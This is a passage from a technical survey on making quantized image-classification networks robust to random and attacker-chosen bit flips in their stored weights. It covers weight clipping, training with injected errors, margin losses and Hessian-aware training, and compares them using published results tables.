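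They credit the smaller flip size, whereas Stutz and colleagues say a smaller range is not why clipping works. The two accounts are compatible because the penalty lowers only the outliers, which makes each flip smaller relative to the ordinary weights, whereas rescaling shrinks the flips and the ordinary weights by the same factor.

The penalty does little for a layer that has no outliers. In the first layer of that ResNet-18, the largest weight was only 1.7 times the 99th percentile, and 92 percent of the layer's most sensitive weights stayed above the sensitivity threshold. Limiting the range also does not stop an attacker who can choose any bit. Without error-correcting codes, the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing within 50 to 100 chosen flips under every defence Rahaman and Bhunia tested, including their own full method and WCAT, which learns its clipping limits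 during training.

### Training with injected errors

Random bit error training adds a second, corrupted run of the network to each training step. As in binarization-aware training, the computer keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. Each step runs as follows:

1. The computer clips the full-precision weights to the limit.
2. It quantizes the clipped weights to 8-bit integers.
3. It runs a batch of images through the network with these quantized weights and computes the gradient of the loss.
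4. It flips each stored bit with probability p, runs the same images through the corrupted network and computes a second gradient.
5. It adds the two gradients and uses the sum to update the full-precision weights, which contain no bit errors.

With a clipping limit of 0.1, a top-bit flip turns a weight of 0.05 into about −0.05. Training computes the second gradient with the weight at −0.05 but applies the update to 0.05. The next step starts from the updated clean weights and draws a new set of flips.

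Training minimizes the expected value of

L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y)

In this formula, x is an image, y its correct class, f the network and L the cross-entropy loss. The clean weights are w, and w̃ are the weights after quantization and random flips. The expectation is over training images and error patterns. Keeping the clean loss in the sum stabilizes training and prevents the test error without bit flips from rising. *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), which describes an early version of the method, gives the clean loss an adjustable coefficient. This coefficient was 1 in the later experiments.

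Injecting bit errors from the start of training can stop a network from learning at all. On CIFAR-10, the researchers started injecting them only once the clean loss had fallen below 1.75. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so a network below 1.75 has already learned something about the images.

The table gives the results for 8-bit SimpleNet on CIFAR-10. Training with random errors used an error rate of 1 percent. All rows except the top one use robust quantization.

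| Training method | Weight limit | Test error without bit errors | Robust test error at a 1% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantization | None | 4.36% | 72.65% |
| Robust quantization alone | None | 4.32% | 32.05% |
| Clipping | 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% |
| Clipping | 0.05 | 5.44% | 7.18% |
| Per-layer clipping | 0.25 | 4.96% | 7.04% |
| Clipping and random errors | 0.1 | 4.90% | 7.41% |
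| Per-layer clipping and random errors | 0.25 | 4.62% | 6.36% |

Most of the improvement comes from quantization and clipping. Training with random bit errors at a clipping limit of 0.1 lowered the robust test error by another 1.5 percentage points. Tightening the limit to 0.05 instead, without injecting errors, lowered it slightly more but raised the ordinary test error. The best network in the table combines random errors with per-layer clipping, and its ordinary test error is only 0.3 percentage points higher than the unclipped network's.

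Training with random bit errors helps more when there are more flips or when clipping alone is not enough. At a bit error rate of 1.5 percent, it reduced SimpleNet's robust test error from 12.22 to 8.65 percent with a clipping limit of 0.1. It reduced the robust test error of ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million weights, from 36.39 to 11.27 percent.

Training with random bit errors is less useful without weight clipping because, on its own, it tended to make the largest weights larger. This widens the quantization range, so each bit flip causes a larger error.

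The second run should double the computation, but training took about three times as long because the researchers had not optimized the code that flips the bits. The finished network runs at its usual speed. Raising the error rate gradually during training, as some earlier methods did, gave slightly worse results than keeping it constant. The same algorithm can also train on flips chosen by an attacker instead of random ones, and the researchers tested networks trained this way against 320 or more chosen flips.

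### Widening the gap without injecting errors

Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, argue that injecting errors is too slow for large networks and often reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results support the first complaint more than the second, since training with random errors barely changed the ordinary test error of the network clipped at 0.1 and lowered it for the network with per-layer clipping. Instead of injecting errors, they change the loss so that training produces larger gaps between the scores.

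Their loss is

−log [ exp(s_i − m) / (exp(s_i − m) + Σ_j exp(s_j)) ]

where s_i is the score of the correct class, j runs over the wrong classes and m is a fixed margin. Because the formula subtracts m from the correct score, the network needs a gap larger by m to reach the same loss as before. A smooth function keeps all scores between −100 and 100, which gives m a fixed meaning. A margin of 32, for example, is 16 percent of the available range. The computer applies the margin only during training.

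On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a 4-bit network trained this way was 15.32 percentage points more accurate at a 1 percent error rate than one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The average gap between its top two scores was about 20 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the gap was only about three times as large, and the network tolerated fewer errors than the FashionMNIST network.

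A wider gap helps only if training increases the gap by a larger factor than the disturbance. Doubling the weights of the last layer, for example, doubles every gap but also doubles any disturbance that reaches that layer. The measured improvements show that training often widens the gap enough to help at 2 and 4 bits, but Yayla and Kumar report smaller gains at 8 bits. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their 8-bit network was difficult to train to high tolerance.

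Yayla and Kumar describe their method as the first, to their knowledge, to make multi-bit networks more tolerant of bit errors without injecting them, although weight clipping had done so five years earlier. They did not compare it with clipping or random bit error training, so it is unclear whether a margin would improve a network that already has clipped weights. Stutz and colleagues had tried a related margin loss, designed for binary networks. At a 1 percent bit error rate, its best setting without clipping reduced the robust test error from 32.05 to 28.65 percent. With weights clipped at 0.1, even its best setting raised the error from 8.93 to 10.17 percent. This result does not rule out a benefit from Yayla and Kumar's loss, because they found that the older loss also trains poorly on multi-bit networks.

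### Fixed patterns and real chips

Before random bit error training was developed, some engineers measured which memory cells failed on a particular chip and trained a network on exactly those errors. Stutz and colleagues tested this approach with a fixed error pattern at a rate of 2.5 percent, or about 1.1 million flips, and a weight limit of 0.15. The trained network had a robust test error of 7.41 percent on that pattern and 61.59 percent on random patterns at the same rate.

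The likely reason is that flips in known places are predictable. If a cell holding a top bit always fails, the chip always reads a stored weight of 0.05 as about −0.1, so training can choose a stored value that is useful once flipped. On a chip where this cell works, the network gets the unflipped value, which may be far from what it needs. Flips in other places also change weights that training did not prepare for flips.

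This dependence is clearest when some of the expected flips are removed. The researchers lowered the bit error rate on the same pattern from 2.5 to 1 percent, leaving only flips the network had trained on. Its error rose from 7.41 to 8.50 percent with clipping and from 7.87 to 14.14 percent without it. On a real chip, a higher and normally safer voltage could therefore make the network less accurate.

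Random bit error training uses a new error pattern at every step, so the network can't adapt to flips in particular places and has to work with many different patterns. Its prediction error falls as the bit error rate falls.

Errors on real chips are not perfectly random, so Stutz and colleagues also tested networks on error maps measured from three chips. They tried several placements of the weights in memory and averaged the results. On one chip, at a bit error rate of about 2.75 percent, a network with per-layer clipping, an overall limit of 0.15 and training at a 2 percent bit error rate had a robust test error of 7.58 percent. Under the same conditions, a network with robust quantization alone had an error of 89.84 percent, no better than guessing.

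On another chip, the errors ran along columns of the memory, and most changed a 0 to a 1. Each row of the error map has 128 bits, enough for 16 weights, so a faulty column affects the same bit position in every sixteenth weight. If that is the top bit, the column can cause many of the largest possible errors. Even so, at a bit error rate of about 1 percent, the network trained on random errors had a robust test error of 7.34 percent, compared with 74 percent for robust quantization alone.

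On the third chip, at the higher of the two error rates measured, adding training with random bit errors to per-layer clipping reduced the robust test error from 16.14 to 8.63 percent. With a single clipping limit for all layers, however, clipping alone did slightly better than the combination, at 11.88 percent against 12.44 percent.

Training for known faults remains useful when the network will stay on one device. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) deals with stuck-at faults, in which a cell permanently holds a 0 or a 1. The method assigns each weight to the nearest value that its working cells can still represent, and adds a training penalty that accounts for the faults. A 4-bit VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 tolerated faults in up to 20 percent of its bits. This rate is not comparable with the 1 percent in the earlier experiments, because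 a stuck cell does no harm when it already holds the right bit and because the method requires knowing which cells are stuck.

### Harder tasks

The bit error rate a network can tolerate depends strongly on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Stutz and colleagues trained networks that worked at bit error rates of up to 20 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a bit error rate of 0.1 percent raised the classification error by more than 3 percentage points, even after training with weight clipping and random bit errors.

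TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, was harder still. In a ResNet-18 with ordinary quantization, a bit error rate of 0.001 percent, or about 940 flips, raised the test error by more than 7 percentage points. Robust quantization and clipping both helped, but random bit error training improved on clipping by less than it had on CIFAR-10, especially when all layers shared one clipping limit. The researchers also had trouble finding one training setting that beat clipping across several bit error rates.

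Training with injected bit errors also raised the ordinary test error on this task. With a clipping limit of 0.1, test error was 42.30 percent after training at a 1 percent bit error rate, compared with 37.42 percent with clipping alone. Delaying the injected errors until the loss fell below 6 helped little. Guessing evenly among 200 classes already gives a loss of about 5.3, so the injection began almost at the start of training.

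These experiments cover flips in the weights, but a low-voltage chip may also keep images and activations in the same unreliable memory. A bit error rate of 0.5 percent in the input images alone raised the error of the best network in the table to about 22 percent. Injecting errors into weights, inputs and activations during training reduced that error to 13.8 percent and helped against errors in the activations. But it also doubled the ordinary test error to 9.16 percent and raised the robust test error at a 1 percent bit error rate in the weights from 6.36 to 11.09 percent.

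### Batch normalization

The robustness of the networks in these experiments also depends on how they normalize each layer's outputs. Most image classifiers use batch normalization, which standardizes the outputs with averages collected during training. Stutz and colleagues instead used group normalization, which calculates new averages from each input. When they put batch normalization back into the network with a weight limit of 0.1, its robust test error at a 1 percent bit error rate rose from 8.93 to 18.32 percent. The difference was larger without clipping. At a bit error rate of 0.5 percent, the error was 52.52 percent with batch normalization and 11.28 percent with group normalization.

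The stored averages seem to be the cause. Bit errors shift a layer's results, and averages collected from an undamaged network no longer fit them. Recalculating the averages from the test images while the errors were present reduced the 52.52 percent to 9.63 percent. This requires processing images in batches.

Switching to group normalization can reduce accuracy, especially in deeper networks. In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it raised the test error without bit errors from 3.67 to 6.81 percent, a larger increase than clipping caused in SimpleNet.

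## Training against flips chosen by an attacker

Random bit error training prepares a network for flips that can occur in any bit. An attacker flips the few bits that matter most, so an obvious extension is to search for those bits during training and teach the network to tolerate flips in them. Researchers already use this approach, called adversarial training, against manipulated input images. For bit flips, the team that developed progressive bit search tried it in 2019 and 2020 and found that it failed, but Stutz and colleagues reported in 2021 that it worked.

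### The early failures

Rakin and colleagues first tried this kind of training in the paper that introduced progressive bit search. For each training batch, they flipped one bit chosen by the search and minimized the losses of the intact network and the damaged copy together. The network became no more robust. They attributed the failure to the number of possible targets, since a network that has learned to tolerate several flips still has other vulnerable bits among its millions.

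He's dissertation gives figures for a similar experiment, in which training minimized

L(f(x; B), t) + α × L(f(x; B + ΔB), t)

Here B stands for the stored weight bits, ΔB for the changes that progressive bit search makes to them, t for the target output and α for the weight given to the second loss. The search picks ΔB during training, and the gradient step treats ΔB as a fixed offset.

An 8-bit ResNet-20 trained this way on CIFAR-10 broke after 9.6 flips on average, compared with 28 for an undefended one. Its accuracy before the attack was also lower, at 87.72 percent instead of 91.84 percent.

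He et al. explain this by a difference between attacks on images and attacks on weights. An attack on an image tends to find similar distortions whatever its random starting point, so training on one helps against the others. With bit flips, even a single image can lead to a huge number of different damaging combinations. The search returns only one of them, and training on all of them is not feasible.

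### Finding many flips at once

Adversarial bit error training, the method of Stutz and colleagues, has almost the same objective. They write it as a min-max problem:

min over w of E [ max over ṽ of L(f(x; w̃), y) ]

with d(ṽ, v) ≤ ε and d(ṽᵢ, vᵢ) ≤ 1

The undamaged weights w are stored as bits v. The attacker replaces these with ṽ, which represents the damaged weights w̃, and d is the number of bits that differ between v and ṽ. The attacker may flip at most ε bits in the whole network and at most one in any weight. The inner maximization searches for the flips that raise the loss most within these limits, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss under those flips. In practice, the weight update also includes the gradient from the undamaged network, as in random bit error training.

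The main difference from the earlier attempts is the inner search. Progressive bit search adds flips one at a time, or a few at a time, and each round took one to two seconds on these networks. The new attack changes all the weights together and then cuts the changes back to the budget:

1. The computer flips a random selection of bits, anywhere from none to the full budget.
2. It runs a batch of images through the damaged network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight.
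3. It moves a full-precision copy of the weights in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It converts the result to integers and restores original bits until the damage fits the budget.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the newly damaged network.

Step 4 is called a projection because it searches for the allowed set of flips closest to the weights that the gradient step produced. It first keeps the changes to the ε weights that moved furthest and restores the rest. With a budget of two flips and four weights that have moved by 0.30, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.05, it keeps only the 0.30 and 0.11 changes. Within each of the top ε weights, it then keeps only the most significant changed bit. If a stored 5 (00000101) has moved to 22 (00010110), three bits differ, and keeping only the highest gives 21 (00010101).

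The full-precision copy in step 3 keeps the accumulated movement of every weight, so a weight that misses the top ε in one round may be selected later. The search can therefore revise its choices, whereas progressive bit search builds each round on the flips it has already made.

A round of the new attack takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds however many flips it is allowed. Training uses ten rounds per batch, so the attack takes about two seconds per batch. Progressive bit search, at five flips per round, would need 32 rounds and at least half a minute to find 160 flips. Stutz and colleagues therefore considered progressive bit search too slow for training.

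### Keeping the training stable

Chosen flips can disrupt learning more than random ones. As with random errors, the researchers injected them only after the network had begun to learn. They also clipped every entry of the training gradient to between −0.05 and 0.05. This gradient clipping, which is separate from weight clipping, was necessary because the loss with chosen flips can be ten to a hundred times the clean loss, so the damaged copy could otherwise dominate the update.

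Even with these measures, the outcome depended heavily on the inner attack's settings, such as its step size. Poor settings could stop the network from learning or leave it with little robustness. Larger flip budgets also made training harder. On CIFAR-10, the researchers report results for training with 160 flips because larger budgets did not improve robustness.

### Results with up to 640 flips

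The main test used the 8-bit SimpleNet on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues searched for damaging flips with 100 test images and measured the error on 9,000 others. They ran the attack 80 times with different settings and random starting points. Some runs allowed flips in any layer, while others allowed them only in the first layer, the last layer or both. Some runs were untargeted, and in others the goal was to force every image into one class.

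The robust test errors below come from the most damaging run for each network, whereas the figures for random bit errors are averages. All four networks use robust quantization, and the lower three also have a weight limit of 0.05.

| Training method | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization alone | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
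| Weight clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random errors (2% rate) | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen flips (160 per batch) | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

The paper's main result is that error at 320 flips falls from above 90 percent to 26.22 percent. Weight clipping alone lowers it by about 30 points. Adding random flips during training lowers it by another 27 points, and training on chosen flips instead of random ones lowers it by a further 8. At 160 and 480 flips, random flips worked better than chosen ones by less than one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

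The researchers were surprised that random bit error training worked so well against chosen flips, because training on random noise usually does little to protect against manipulated images. They attribute this to the number of flips. At a 2 percent bit error rate, training corrupts about 880,000 bits at every step, including some 110,000 top bits, while the attacker can flip at most 640. But each chosen flip does far more harm. In the earlier experiments, 440,000 random flips raised the error of a network with a limit of 0.05 only to about 7 percent, whereas 320 chosen flips raised it to 61 percent.

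Training on chosen flips made a much larger difference on MNIST. With 240 flips, the error was 90.11 percent after training with clipping alone, 81.16 percent after training with random errors and 41.66 percent after training with chosen flips. Making the inner attack targeted, with a new random target class each time, lowered the error to 31.23 percent. With only 80 flips, training with random errors did about as well as training with chosen flips, and the error was around 10 percent.

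On TinyImageNet, training on chosen flips helped only over a narrow range of flip counts. At 160 flips, the error was 61.06 percent after training on chosen flips, 76.74 percent after training on random errors and 82.94 percent with clipping alone. At 240 flips, all three networks had errors above 96 percent. Training on chosen flips raised the ordinary test error from 37.42 to 37.83 percent, while training on random errors raised it to 42.30 percent.

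The researchers suspect that the gains are smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST partly because clipping is already effective on CIFAR-10. The first layer is especially vulnerable, and it contains a larger share of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network than in the MNIST network, which may help clipping spread the computation over more weights.

### Why the two teams disagree

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the teams trained different networks in different ways. The earlier experiments used progressive bit search, and at least the 2019 version injected only one flip per batch. Stutz and colleagues injected up to 160 flips, from a new random starting point each time, so their training covered a much wider range of damage.

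They also always combined adversarial training with weight clipping. Without a limit on the weights, training on injected flips can enlarge the largest ones, as it did with random bit errors. The network in He's dissertation had no such limit, which could explain why training left it weaker than before, though neither team tested this. An experiment with chosen flips but no clipping would help settle the question.

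Another possible cause of the failure is that the injected flips disrupted learning. ResNet-20 lost about four points of accuracy in the failed experiment, while SimpleNet lost only 0.2 points when the researchers added chosen flips to clipping. In describing the failed experiment, He mentions neither a delayed start nor gradient clipping.

SimpleNet was also much harder to break than ResNet-20, even with robust quantization alone. It has about 20 times as many weights and uses group normalization. After 160 flips from progressive bit search, its error was 34.42 percent, whereas the ordinary ResNet-20 broke after 28 flips. When Stutz and colleagues replaced group normalization with batch normalization in the clipped SimpleNet, its error after 160 such flips rose from 14.84 to 89.48 percent. They note that the 2019 attack experiments used batch normalization.

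The later results weaken He's argument about the number of combinations. Random bit error training includes an attacker's chosen combination only by chance, yet it greatly improved robustness to such combinations on CIFAR-10. A network evidently does not need to be trained on every damaging combination. Training can make it less dependent on individual weights in general, particularly when clipping stops it from relying on a few large ones. The argument remains plausible for a network trained with only one flip per batch, since it can learn to tolerate those particular flips without changing much else.

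### FAT-RABBIT

Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues (2024) pursue this broader aim directly in *FAT-RABBIT*. Their fault-aware training is meant to leave few weights with a large influence on the network's output. An attack that uses only a few flips depends on such weights, so making them scarce should hinder any search method, including one the defender has not anticipated. An attacker may still be able to combine many flips that are individually harmless.

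The paper also introduces M-SAM, an optimizer for the large weight changes that bit flips can cause. The name suggests a variant of sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss surface. Ordinary flatness may not help with changes this large, because it describes the loss surface only close to the trained weights.

*FAT-RABBIT* reports that the basic training made networks more robust to targeted bit-flip attacks, and that M-SAM preserved more accuracy under attack. Neither method requires additional hardware, which matters for the custom low-power chips they are intended for.

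### How much depends on the attack

A network trained against one search method may still be vulnerable to another. Stutz and colleagues tested three of their CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks, all limited to 320 flips. The table gives the highest robust test error each attack achieved. The last-layer and first-layer attacks include both targeted and untargeted runs.

| Attack | Robust quantization alone | Weight clipping | Clipping and chosen flips |
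|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | 89.01% | 24.96% | 15.53% |
| New attack, untargeted, all layers | 8.54% | 24.04% | 10.01% |
| New attack, targeted, all layers | 91.18% | 35.20% | 20.20% |
| New attack, last layer only | 91.18% | 35.86% | 26.22% |
| New attack, first layer only | 89.06% | 60.76% | 12.33% |

The untargeted attack on all layers would give a misleading ranking by itself. Under it, the undefended network has the lowest error of the three, 8.54 percent, but four other attacks raise that network's error to about 90 percent. The researchers found that this untargeted attack easily gets stuck when its step size is wrong. An attack that forces all images into one class has a simpler goal and usually does more damage.

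Progressive bit search did more damage than the untargeted all-layer attack to every network in the table. The new attack is stronger overall because it also includes targeted and single-layer versions. It was also run 80 times, compared with five for progressive bit search.

The single-layer results also show how incomplete the searches are. An attacker who can flip bits in any layer could choose the same bits as one restricted to the first layer, so a perfect search over all layers would do at least as much damage. Against the clipped network, however, the two all-layer versions reached errors of only 24.04 and 35.20 percent, while the first-layer attack reached 60.76 percent. The 26.22 percent error for adversarial training is therefore the worst these searches found, and a better search might find a higher one.

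In these tests, the robustness carried over to other attacks. Training on chosen flips improved on clipping alone under all five attacks, including progressive bit search, which the training had not used. The error fell from 60.76 to 12.33 percent in the first-layer attack, but only from 35.86 to 26.22 percent in the last-layer attack, which left the last layer as the weakest point.

A weaker search can overstate robustness by a wide margin when the attacker can flip more bits. The network trained on chosen flips had an error of 25.91 percent after 640 flips from progressive bit search, but 77.43 percent after 640 flips from the most damaging version of the new attack. For a network trained on random errors, progressive bit search needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the error above 90 percent, but the new attack raised it to 80.36 percent with 640.

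Stutz and colleagues compare the 2,253 flips with the 541 that He and colleagues needed to break their binarized ResNet-20. This is a weak comparison of the two defences because SimpleNet is much larger. Stutz and colleagues also point out that a targeted attack needed only 35 flips against the binarized network. A count from progressive bit search is therefore weak evidence of how well either network would resist a stronger search.

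The targeted attacks in these experiments all tried to force every image into one class, and the researchers measured success by overall test error. An attack that redirects only one class and preserves the others would barely change that error, so it is unclear whether training on chosen flips protects against it.

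## Training for flatter loss surfaces

Training against chosen flips requires simulating a particular attack, and a different attack may find weaknesses that the training missed. Flattening the loss surface needs no simulated attack. If small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, the network should tolerate many kinds of small damage. Pranto, Kim and colleagues developed a method of this kind, Hessian-aware training, and tested it on bit flips, which often change weights by large amounts. In the journal version of their paper, *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (2026), they report 20 to 50 percent fewer bits whose flip alone destroys 90 to 100 percent of a network's accuracy. The detailed figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

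### Curvature and the Hessian trace

Each weight has its own curvature, but moving one weight also changes the gradients of the others. The Hessian, H, is the square matrix of all these rates of change. The entry H_ij is the rate at which the gradient of weight i changes as weight j moves. The diagonal entries, H_ii, are the curvatures of the individual weights, and their sum is the trace, tr(H).

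If a disturbance adds an amount δ_i to each weight w_i, the loss becomes approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

where g_i is the gradient for weight i. Suppose the disturbances are random and independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The gradient term then averages to zero, because each δ_i is as likely to push the loss down as up. The products δ_i δ_j for two different weights also average to zero. Only the squares δ_i² remain, and each averages σ². The expected rise in the loss is therefore

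½ × σ² × tr(H)

If a network has two weights with curvatures of 4 and 2 and an interaction of 1, the trace is 4 + 2 = 6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the loss by about ½ × 0.01 × 6 = 0.03 on average. The interaction does not affect this average. Halving the trace would halve the expected rise, so the trace is a natural target for training. Both *Hessian-aware Training* and *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) use it. The latter relies on the same link between random disturbances and the trace, and requires the disturbances to average zero in every layer.

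### Where the approximation fails

Bit flips break the assumptions behind this formula in several ways, most obviously because they can change a weight by a large amount. For example, a two-class classifier with a single weight w = 5 and loss ln(1 + e^−w) gives the correct class a probability of 99.3 percent. The loss surface is very flat at this point, with a gradient of −0.0067 and a curvature of 0.0066.

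In 8-bit storage, this weight is the integer 127 with a scale of 5/127. Flipping the least significant bit lowers the integer to 126. The approximation gives a loss increase of 0.00027, which is correct to two digits. Flipping the most significant bit turns 127 into −1, and the weight falls to about −0.04. The approximation gives an increase of 0.12, but the true increase is 0.71, and the classifier chooses the wrong class. The approximation is too low because the Hessian describes the surface only at the trained weight, where it is flat, and the surface is steep further away.

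The weight changes caused by bit flips also don't average to zero. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight always lowers a positive weight and raises a negative one. An attacker also selects flips that make the gradient term large and positive, and the trace contains no information about the gradient.

The Hessian trace sums curvature over all the weights, but an attacker needs to change only a few of them. Pranto and colleagues measured an average trace of 3,809 in ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, or about 0.00035 for each of the 11 million weights. Even if the second-order approximation held, a flip that moved a weight with this average curvature by 1.28 would add only about 0.0003 to the loss through curvature. This fits the finding that random flips in 8-bit networks do little harm. The weights that progressive bit search picks must be far from average, and a lower trace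 doesn't guarantee that they have become safer.

### The training algorithm

The Hessian of a network with 11 million weights has about 120 trillion entries, too many to compute or store. Hessian-aware training estimates its trace with Hutchinson's method, which uses random vectors v that assign +1 or −1 to each weight with equal probability. The product vᵀHv is the sum of H_ij v_i v_j over all pairs of weights. Its average equals the trace because v_i² is always 1 and v_i v_j averages to zero when i and j differ.

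In the two-weight example, the vector (1, 1) gives 4 + 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the vector (1, −1) gives 4 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. Their average is 6, the exact trace. In a large network, a few random vectors give only a noisy estimate. To get each value without building the Hessian, the computer calculates the gradient, multiplies it by v, and differentiates the result.

Each training step then runs as follows:

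1. The computer calculates the ordinary loss L on a batch of images.
2. It draws random sign vectors and averages vᵀHv over them to estimate the trace.
3. It compares the current curvature with an earlier level, τ.
4. If the curvature is higher, it minimizes L + α × tr(H) in this step. Otherwise it minimizes L alone.
5. It updates the weights and records the new curvature level.

The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. Pranto and colleagues used 1 for the small MNIST networks, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet. They included the condition in step 4 because applying the penalty at every step made training unstable. The printed algorithm defines τ as a median of curvature estimates, but the text describes it once as the average of earlier traces and once as the value from the previous epoch (pass over the training data).

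It is similarly unclear which part of the trace the researchers penalize. The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Curvature is usually much larger along a few directions than along the rest, and the researchers report using only the 50 largest eigenvalues. But the printed algorithm averages over random sign vectors, which estimates the whole trace. Isolating the largest eigenvalues takes a further procedure that the algorithm doesn't include.

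Whatever the exact penalty, the trained networks had flatter loss surfaces. On CIFAR-10, the average trace fell 28 percent, from 3,809 to 2,730. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.14 instead of 0.19. On MNIST, the trace fell from 124 to 87, but these measurements varied widely, with standard deviations of 64 and 39 respectively.

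Differentiating twice increased the time for an epoch of CIFAR-10 training from 36 seconds to 342. For ImageNet, the researchers started from trained networks and penalized only the curvature of the last layer while fine-tuning all the weights. With this approach, training ResNet-50 took about 1.18 times as long as ordinary training. Extending the penalty to the last four layers raised this to about 2.3 times.

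### Fewer dangerous weights, but still millions

Pranto and colleagues counted erratic parameters by flipping bits one at a time in floating-point networks. They tested every bit in the two MNIST networks, the exponent bits in ResNet-18 and only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet networks. DeiT-tiny is a small image classifier built on the transformer, the design that language models also use.

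| Network and dataset | Weights tested | Erratic share, ordinary training | Erratic share, Hessian-aware | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseNet, MNIST | 21,840 | 48.3% | 38.8% | 98.73% → 98.66% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 44,470 | 46.6% | 34.6% | 99.61% → 98.91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | 40.1% | 33.6% | 92.43% → 93.68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.8 million | about 38% | about 32% | 76.13% → 75.09% |
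| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet | 4.5 million | 43.7% | 36.8% | 72.19% → 71.93% |

The ResNet-50 shares in the table are based on the paper's counts of 5.28 and 4.46 million erratic weights. The paper's printed percentages, 43.35 and 36.59, are too high for those counts, but the relative improvement is similar either way. The paper calls the accuracy changes negligible, but ResNet-50's accuracy fell by a full percentage point.

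About a sixth of the erratic parameters disappeared in the three larger networks. That leaves 3.7 million in ResNet-18, 1.6 million in DeiT-tiny and about 4.5 million in ResNet-50, where the test covered only half of the convolutional weights. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one of these parameters. Even flipping the top exponent bit of a random weight in DeiT-tiny does serious damage 37 percent of the time, down from 44 percent.

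In ResNet-50, the number of weights in which a single bit flip destroys more than 90 percent of the accuracy fell by about half. This reduction is more useful against accidental faults. A random flip in a top exponent bit is still likely to do serious damage, but it is less likely to destroy nearly all of the accuracy.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from flatness. The researchers trained the ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with stochastic gradient descent and the Hessian-aware ones with RMSProp, a different method of updating weights. For ImageNet, they compared their fine-tuned networks with the downloaded originals, not with copies fine-tuned for just as long without the penalty. In ResNet-50, they penalized only the last layer's curvature, yet the erratic share fell slightly more in the convolutional layers (6.0 points) than in the last layer (5.4 points).

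Another possible explanation, unrelated to curvature, is that training left more of the weights negative. ReLU often cancels the damage when a flip makes a weight hugely negative, so this change would lower the erratic share by itself. Comparing the signs of the weights before and after training would be an easy test.

### Flip counts and a retest

The gains look larger under progressive bit search. An ImageNet ResNet-18 needed 31 flips instead of 13 to fall to 0.1 percent accuracy, and a ResNet-50 needed 29 instead of 11. The preprint gives only one number for each network, although counts from this attack can vary widely between runs. Its figures for the ordinary networks are identical to the medians that Rakin and colleagues published in 2019. An increase of 18 flips in both networks is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the factor of 2.4 to 2.6 is only a rough estimate.

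Accuracy also collapses well before the final flip. In a test of how well the method combines with RADAR, a defence that checks stored weights against saved signatures, 15 flips reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 from about 69 to 0.19 percent and that of a Hessian-aware one to 15.29 percent. The preprint calls these flips random, but they were probably chosen deliberately, since 100 random flips had barely affected an 8-bit ResNet-18 in 2019. If so, the Hessian-aware network had lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy after about half of the 31 flips.

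RADAR then restored the ordinary network to 60.18 percent and the Hessian-aware one to 64.88 percent. Hessian-aware training also worked well with NeuroPots, a defence that plants decoy neurons to attract an attacker's flips. With 150 decoys, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost a tenth of its accuracy after 17 flips, and a Hessian-aware one after 31. With only 30 decoys, the Hessian-aware network took 16 flips, about as many as the ordinary network took with 150. Training for flatter loss surfaces may be more useful for reducing the overhead of such defences than as a defence on its own.

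An independent test found almost no benefit from Hessian-aware training. Rahaman and Bhunia applied it to an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the network with progressive bit search. After 10 flips, its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 41 percent for an ordinary network. After 25 flips, both were at 11 percent. When an error-correcting code protected the most sensitive 1 percent of the weights, the Hessian-aware network had 31 percent accuracy after 200 flips and the ordinary one had 26 percent.

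This was a single run of ten epochs of fine-tuning, not the original recipe, so it doesn't refute the ImageNet results, but it does show that Hessian-aware training doesn't always produce the gain. The share of highly sensitive weights, those whose gradient times flip size exceeded the threshold, barely changed, from 1.00 percent before training to 1.01 percent after.

In another experiment, they trained a network with a strong penalty on the gradients of its most sensitive weights and no limit on the weight range. The share of weights rated highly sensitive by the gradient-based measure fell from 1 to 0.35 percent. But when the researchers actually flipped sign bits, the 100 worst flips they found still raised the loss by an average of 0.031, the same as in the original network. Penalizing the size of the whole gradient reduced this slightly, to 0.026. Limiting the range of the weights,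 which makes the flips themselves smaller, had reduced it to 0.012. For 8-bit networks, shrinking the flips seems more reliable than flattening the loss surface around the trained weights.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

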